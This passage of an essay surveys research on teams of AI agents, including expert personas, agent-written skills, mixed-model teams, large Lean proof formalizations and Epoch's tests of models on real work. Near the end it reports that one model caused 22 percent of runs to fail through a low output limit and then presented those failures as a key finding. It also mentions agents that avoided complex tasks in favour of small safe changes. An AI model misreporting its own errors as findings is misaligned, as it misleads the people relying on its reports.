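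*Principled Personas* (2025) found large differences between models. When Gemma-2-27b was assigned a very narrow expert role, it did significantly worse on 22 percent of tasks and better on half as many. With one type of expert role, Llama-3.1-70B did better on 37 percent of tasks and significantly worse on none. Irrelevant roles often hurt every model's performance. Gemma-2-27b and Llama-3.1-70B date from 2024 and newer models have overtaken them, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

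Two studies suggest that giving a model an expert role mostly affects how its answers read. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models. On MMLU, an exam of factual knowledge, every version of the expert role lowered accuracy, though shorter descriptions lowered it less. On a test that grades written answers, long descriptions of an expert raised scores in five of eight categories. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found only small differences overall. Roles helped most when people wanted advice, as in medicine and psychology. Some of this benefit may come from style, because the models that graded the answers may favor professional vocabulary.

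One would expect this if a title adds no knowledge, just as calling Hugh a metallurgist doesn't make him one. Roles can still help divide the work, for instance by having one copy look for mistakes while another solves the problem. Tran and Kiela tried a team with two solvers, a fact finder and a skeptic, but at 500 tokens it averaged 36.5 percent, below the single copy's 39.0.

### Expertise as written instructions

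Written instructions can give a copy expertise that an assigned role can't. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such instructions help on 87 tasks in eight fields. Its "skills" are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts or worked examples, that an agent can open when it needs them. People with experience in each field wrote each skill for a whole class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task.

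In one task, agents had to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without instructions, they used simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9 percent of the time. Instructions that named the distribution the US Geological Survey normally uses and explained how to fit it raised the pass rate to 68.5 percent. The models had probably read about this distribution during training, but they needed a hydrologist's knowledge that it was the right one for the task.

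Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from 2026. Instructions raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. The difference between fields fits the idea that every copy already has most of the written expertise in some of them. With instructions, MiniMax M2.7 had a pass rate of 34.9 percent, slightly above the 32.7 percent that GLM 5.1, a stronger model, reached without them.

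Short and medium-length instructions raised pass rates by about 20 percentage points. The longest raised them by less than one point, but only five tasks had instructions that long. Agents did worse with instructions on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they followed a complicated procedure when a simpler method would have worked.

The average gain is probably higher than most users would see, because the researchers chose instructions of above-average quality and dropped tasks on which instructions made no measurable difference. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) also objects that agents in such tests get the right instructions for the task, whereas in practice they must choose from whatever library is installed. It proposes testing both situations.

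The more important condition in SkillsBench for a tree is the one where agents wrote their own instructions. One copy studied the task and wrote a guide, but was told not to solve it. A fresh copy then tried to solve the task with only that guide.

| Model and agent software | No instructions | Written by a copy | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
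| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The copies' guides led to worse results than having no guide, but not always because the guides were bad. In ten of the twelve GPT-5.5 and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined in detail, the second copy never opened the guide. In one Claude run, the first copy produced a correct solution but left it in a temporary folder, as instructed. The session ended while it was still writing the guide, so the run counted as a failure. Other guides contained mistakes stated with confidence. A guide for measuring vital signs by radar replaced several cross-checks with a single script that did not flag its own implausible results. The relay programmers had some of the same problems with notes from strangers.

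Other researchers have had better results when agents can test and revise what they write. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that creates skills, evaluates them and stores them for later. On the tasks for which it had made skills, it scored 85.2 percent with its own skills, 81.2 with human-written ones and 74.9 with none. Those may have been the tasks that suited it best. Claude Code, tested in the same way, did slightly worse with its own skills than with human-written ones. These scores can't be compared with those in the table, because SkillsBench has changed many of its tasks between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains.

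Shen, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write instructions, or skills. After each edit, another agent tries a task with the old version and with the new one, and the model gets a reward if the new version works better. The resulting skills were more effective than those from hand-designed methods. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) distinguishes how well a model writes skills from how much it benefits from reading them. The SkillsBench result mixes the two, since a good guide scores the same as no guide if the agent doesn't open it.

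So within a few months, the finding that copies can't write useful instructions for each other proved too broad. But the methods that work depend on repeated trials and on keeping what the agent learned. Weak HCH allows neither inside the tree, though distillation could provide both between rounds.

### Teams of different models

Companies train their models on different data and in different ways, so a team of models from different companies is a little more like a firm than a team of copies is. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) had several models propose answers, which another model then combined. Different models together gave consistently better results than one model did. The models also had different strengths. WizardLM, for example, was good at proposing answers but poor at combining other models' answers.

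*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) then asked whether mixing different models helps at all. Replacing copies of a team's best model with other models adds variety but brings in weaker members. Suppose the best model is right 80 percent of the time and its copies always make the same mistakes, so a vote among three copies is also right 80 percent of the time. If two other models, each right 70 percent of the time, replace two of the copies, and all three models make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right 82.6 percent of the time. If the two replacements are each right only 60 percent of the time, that figure falls to 74.4 percent.

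Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of answers has a correlation of ρ, then n answers carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n is. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates a similar ceiling for debating teams. On hard exam questions, a team of copies of any size was worth at most 1.18 independent members, and a team of mixed models at most 1.86. On hard arithmetic problems, the ceilings were 1.74 and 2.85.

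*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports an even larger advantage for variety. Two agents with different models and different assigned roles did better than 16 identical agents. Different roles helped even when the agents used the same model. Roles can make copies try different approaches without making any of them more knowledgeable, so this result is consistent with the studies of expert personas.

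Mixed teams did worse in several other experiments. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams that combined small open models scored below teams made up only of the better model in six of eight cases. On hard arithmetic, debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8 percent, but a mix of Qwen and Llama scored 33.7 percent. These models date from 2024, and the study's warning applies only to debate without guidance. With stronger models from 2025, Kim and colleagues found that mixed centralized teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams without a leader scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member.

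Part of the disagreement comes from what mixed teams are compared with. A mixed team can easily beat the average of the teams made of copies of each member and still lose to the best of them. How the members communicate also matters. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) varied both this and the mix of models. Every team of copies scored zero on at least one task, while a team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini never did. But the advantage of mixing models disappeared when they exchanged complete solutions, because their answers became alike within one round.

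Whether variety helped in debate depended on how easily the models could find faults in a solution. On a packing problem where faults are easy to find, mixed teams produced a valid solution in ten of ten runs and teams of copies in two. On a number problem where faults are hard to find, teams of copies succeeded in six of ten runs and mixed teams never did.

Mixed teams may also have more trouble working together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams with the average of teams made up of copies of each member. The mixed teams scored 3.3 points lower on coordination and 1.1 points higher on basic tasks. Firms face a similar problem on a larger scale when specialists have more skills between them but understand one another less well.

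Sharing notes may avoid some of these problems. *AgentFugue* (2026) started with Qwen3.5-35B and added DeepSeek-v4-Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5 one at a time. The models shared a store of findings. Every model did better as the team grew, and the weaker ones improved most. Each added model also brought more computing, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models being different.

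### The gain each experiment isolates

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Gain it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues; Tran and Kiela | One copy or several, with equal computing | Dividing the work without specialists |
| Zhang and colleagues | How many levels of calls the model can make | Giving full attention to a small piece |
| Meyerson and colleagues | Nothing in the main run, but every copy had the same plan | Carrying out a known plan reliably |
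| *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* | The role in the prompt | Having a job title without new knowledge |
| Li and colleagues | Whether instructions exist, and who wrote them | Using knowledge that somebody else acquired |
| *The Interaction Tax* | Same or different models, and how they communicate | Having members with different strengths |

None of these experiments isolates the gain from practice, which Becker and Murphy's θ measures. Researchers could test it by training one copy of a model on 10,000 metallurgy cases and another on 10,000 tax cases, then comparing that pair with two copies both trained on 5,000 cases from each subject. A third pair, both trained on all 20,000 cases, would show whether one model can learn both subjects as well as a specialist learns one.

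## Large agent teams at work: what the records show

Companies now run teams of AI agents much larger than those in the controlled experiments, and in 2026 several of them published accounts of what their teams did. The most detailed accounts describe teams that rewrote famous proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Six questions make it easier to compare such teams with a tree of copies:

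1. Were the agents copies of one model?
2. Did they keep different roles, notes or memories?
3. How long did each agent work?
4. What did human specialists decide?
5. Could a computer check the parts?
6. How much did the work depend on facts known only inside the organization?

### Three very large proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records day by day how a team of agents running the company's model, Claude, rewrote a version of that proof in August 2026. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents running a newer model repeated the task.

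Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a bigger project, the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the outline that the agents received at the start.

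| | Fermat, August | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Outline of the proof | A published version of Wiles's argument | 60 statements and a one-sentence sketch | 108 milestones from 139 papers and books |

In each Fermat run, all the agents were copies of one general-purpose model. Axiom's agents may have run more than one model, so the Fermat runs are better evidence about identical copies. None of the three teams needed much inside knowledge, because the mathematics was in published papers. The agents did need local facts about the project itself, such as which lemmas were still open, but a shared record could hold those.

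### How the agents kept track of the work

Anthropic reports that several early attempts at Fermat failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a shared graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on.

In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain why agents shouldn't all edit one set of files. Changing one lemma forces the computer to recheck every file that depends on it, and agents working in the same file interfere with one another. On Prove2Me, nobody can change a published statement, and each proof is separate from the statement it proves.

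Suppose theorem T follows from lemmas A and B. One agent writes a proof of T that uses A and B before anyone has proved them, and Lean checks that T follows from them. Other agents then prove A and B, or split them into smaller lemmas. The agent that worked on T never has to read those proofs. If A is false, no agent can prove it, and the agents have to find another route to T.

An amplification tree is supposed to work the same way, except that a parent usually has no automatic way to check that its children's answers fit together. Byrnes's laser specialist and algorithm specialist can both answer correctly and still miss the cheaper design, and no program detects the omission.

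The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* argues that only the coordination platform changed between failure and success. That is slightly too strong, because the later attempt started with about 7 percent of the final proof's non-boilerplate lines, left over from the failed attempts. But the team succeeded without adding any specialists. In Becker and Murphy's model, easier coordination does little for such a team, but here it seems to have made a large difference, presumably because the proof was too big for one agent to keep track of.

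The second team, of 1,000 agents, managed without Prove2Me. Its agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, and a grader checked each proof they submitted. But this team had a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, so the first team may still have needed the platform.

Software companies have also found that organization matters. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares an old and a new way of organizing agents to rebuild the database program SQLite from scratch. The better-coordinated agents produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

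### Copies that check other copies

In the August run, agents usually reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. A second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. So a copy that uses a different method can catch another copy's mistake.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 percent of proved statements were faithful to the intended mathematics. On Prove2Me, people therefore check the main goal, the definitions it depends on and the milestones, and leave the thousands of smaller lemmas to the agents.

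This works because the smaller lemmas matter only if they help prove the goal. A badly chosen lemma wastes time, but it can't make the final theorem wrong. For Fermat, the goal fits on one line, and an independent tool confirmed that it was the right statement. A contract or a research plan has no one-line goal that a computer can check, so a bad division of the work near the top of the tree could spoil the result without anyone noticing.

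The finished proof also contains a lot of repetition. About two weeks after the August run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof. Claude reported that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Vaniver had predicted this kind of waste for a tree working on a mathematical conjecture. The repetition didn't stop the agents from finishing, but it makes the result harder to use. After an update to Lean, 19 percent of the proof files needed individual repairs.

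A human team led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London, whose project has five years of funding, is writing general results that other people can read and reuse. Claude proved restricted versions just strong enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, and it adapted files from Buzzard's project, so comparing its eleven days with the project's five years of funding is misleading.

### Roles, memory and length of life

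The team of 1,000 divided its labor without specialization. One agent was the lead, with instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the other 999 were helpers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, introduced more roles, also without specialization, after its agents avoided big, complex tasks and made small, safe changes instead. Some agents then planned the work, while others carried it out or judged it.

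An agent can do far more work in a day than one of Christiano's one-day copies of Hugh. No agent in the second Fermat run could have worked for more than 28.7 hours, but the team wrote about two billion tokens, or about two million per agent. If a token is three quarters of a word, a person typing 40 words a minute would need 78 eight-hour days to write two million tokens.

In the August run, some steps also built on an agent's earlier work. On the tenth day, Claude took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that another agent had expected to take weeks. Claude explained that a proof it had written two days before already contained most of the hard part. A node in weak HCH couldn't draw on its earlier work in this way.

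A project led from Tsinghua University relied on memory even more heavily. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the team spent about seven months on four theorems that form part of the same classification of finite simple groups. Its system kept a map of the proof that also recorded failed approaches, so that agents wouldn't repeat them. The longest chain of dependent results had 458 layers. One run lasted more than nine days, and the system compressed its notes hundreds of times, much as the nodes keep shortening theirs so that reading them never takes up a whole life.

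Shorter sessions can also add up to a large product. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. They used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code that can build the Linux operating system's kernel. On average, each session added about 50 lines to the finished program and cost $10. This is closer to Ought's relay, with the important difference that a computer could run and test the shared code.

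Most of these teams are closer to strong HCH than to weak HCH, because they had a shared memory and some agents worked for a long time. But they don't show that copies can form a society like the one Wentworth finds more promising. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a clear request and return a clear result. They still have trouble treating one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

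### What people decided

In August, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. They occasionally set priorities, with messages such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". But the agents followed a published exposition of the argument by Wiles and Richard Taylor, so mathematicians had already worked out the main steps.

The agents still split up a lot of the work themselves. Published proofs skip steps that seem obvious to experts, but Lean requires every step. Claude's final proof uses 29,511 theorems, and the agents wrote nearly all of the intermediate statements. Their work was comparable to that of the middle group in Prony's project, plus the adding and subtracting, while Wiles and his colleagues had already done the work of the top group.

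Axiom's project involved more people. Cureton and colleagues list 31 contributors. Eight worked on the mathematics and 26 on the engineering, counting four who did both. So a human team with different specialties directed the agents and gave them an outline that already included the main milestones.

The agents' work exposed many mistakes in the published proof. Most were small, but Axiom called 34 of them noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a 1986 proof of the theorem relied on a false claim. The repair needed a new theorem, which the system proved with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had both worked on the original classification. The new theorem built on a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976.

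Axiom turned to specialists when the published plan failed. Lyons and Solomon may have supplied knowledge that the agents lacked, or they may only have made the repair faster. Nobody ran the project without them, so it is unknown whether the agents would have fixed the gap alone.

### What the agents already knew

These projects show that copies can finish very large jobs when the parts have clear boundaries and a computer can check them. The agents had already learned the mathematics in training, so the projects don't test Christiano's harder case, in which copies that have never studied a subject must together produce an expert's work.

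The August record contains many examples. At one point, Claude couldn't remember why the prime 5 needs special care in Wiles's argument. It recalled the number of a relevant proposition in Wiles's paper, then reconstructed the reason from other results it remembered. Another time, it misremembered a number as 1, noticed that this didn't fit a formula it also knew, and corrected it to 2. An expert returning to the subject after a while might work the same way.

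The second run shows this more directly because the 1,000 agents had no internet access. They had Lean's mathematical library and the lemmas and definitions from Anthropic, but had to supply most of the missing argument from what they already knew. If none of them had known any advanced number theory, a list of 60 statements would have been much less useful.

A closer test would start with a model whose training data contained no group theory. Copies would receive introductory textbooks and a theorem to prove, with no list of milestones, and each copy would have a short time limit. Researchers could increase the number of copies and compare the results with those of a single long-lived copy. If a large team succeeded where the single copy failed, that would be evidence that decomposition can replace some expertise. Lean would still make the task easier than most, because the copies could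 check immediately whether a proof was correct.

Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics, so the projects also aren't evidence that agents can only translate proofs people have already found.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested models on work that a proof checker can't verify, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for revisions if an employee had submitted it.

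Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a later round with six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of general capability. None of the six met the employee standard on any task.

Epoch graded individual models, not teams of copies, so this doesn't test decomposition. But the work requires much more inside knowledge than the mathematical projects. People who work at Epoch know what its readers already understand and which results its researchers consider important, and they have seen colleagues reject many drafts. Some of this is local knowledge in Hayek's sense, and some is a shared sense of quality that perhaps nobody has written down.

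One of the failures fits this explanation. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its charts and asked for a new graphic. The model's version was cluttered, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. The examples may not have conveyed what the designer had learned from working there, but plenty of designers who have never worked at Epoch would also avoid a cluttered chart.

Other failures look more like weak judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A careful researcher from any organization should have noticed the mistake. Hong also found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

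Neither of the two best-known models in the later round had worked at Epoch, yet Fable 5.2 met 17 percentage points more of the standard than GPT-6.2 Astra. Unless Fable 5.2 had learned more about Epoch's habits in training, Astra must have lost at least 17 of its 35 missing points for some other reason, so a lack of inside knowledge can explain at most 18.

A team of copies might fix some of these problems. A second copy could ask why so many runs in the experiment returned nothing, as the reviewers in the Fermat project questioned one another's lemmas. It would help less with the cluttered chart if it shared the first copy's taste, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found that communicating agents can do much better than independent ones, but may do worse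 without a clear measure of progress.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, though a contractor may have to meet a lower standard than an employee.

Epoch could separate inside knowledge from ability by giving the same tasks and materials to experienced researchers and designers who had never worked there. If they also scored around 80 percent, most of Fable 5.2's remaining shortfall would probably come from Epoch's own standards and habits. If they scored close to 100 percent, the model would be missing skills that outside professionals already have. Epoch could also show the models the grading criteria before they start. A large improvement would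 suggest that they had lacked a description of what Epoch wanted, which is much easier to supply than better judgment.
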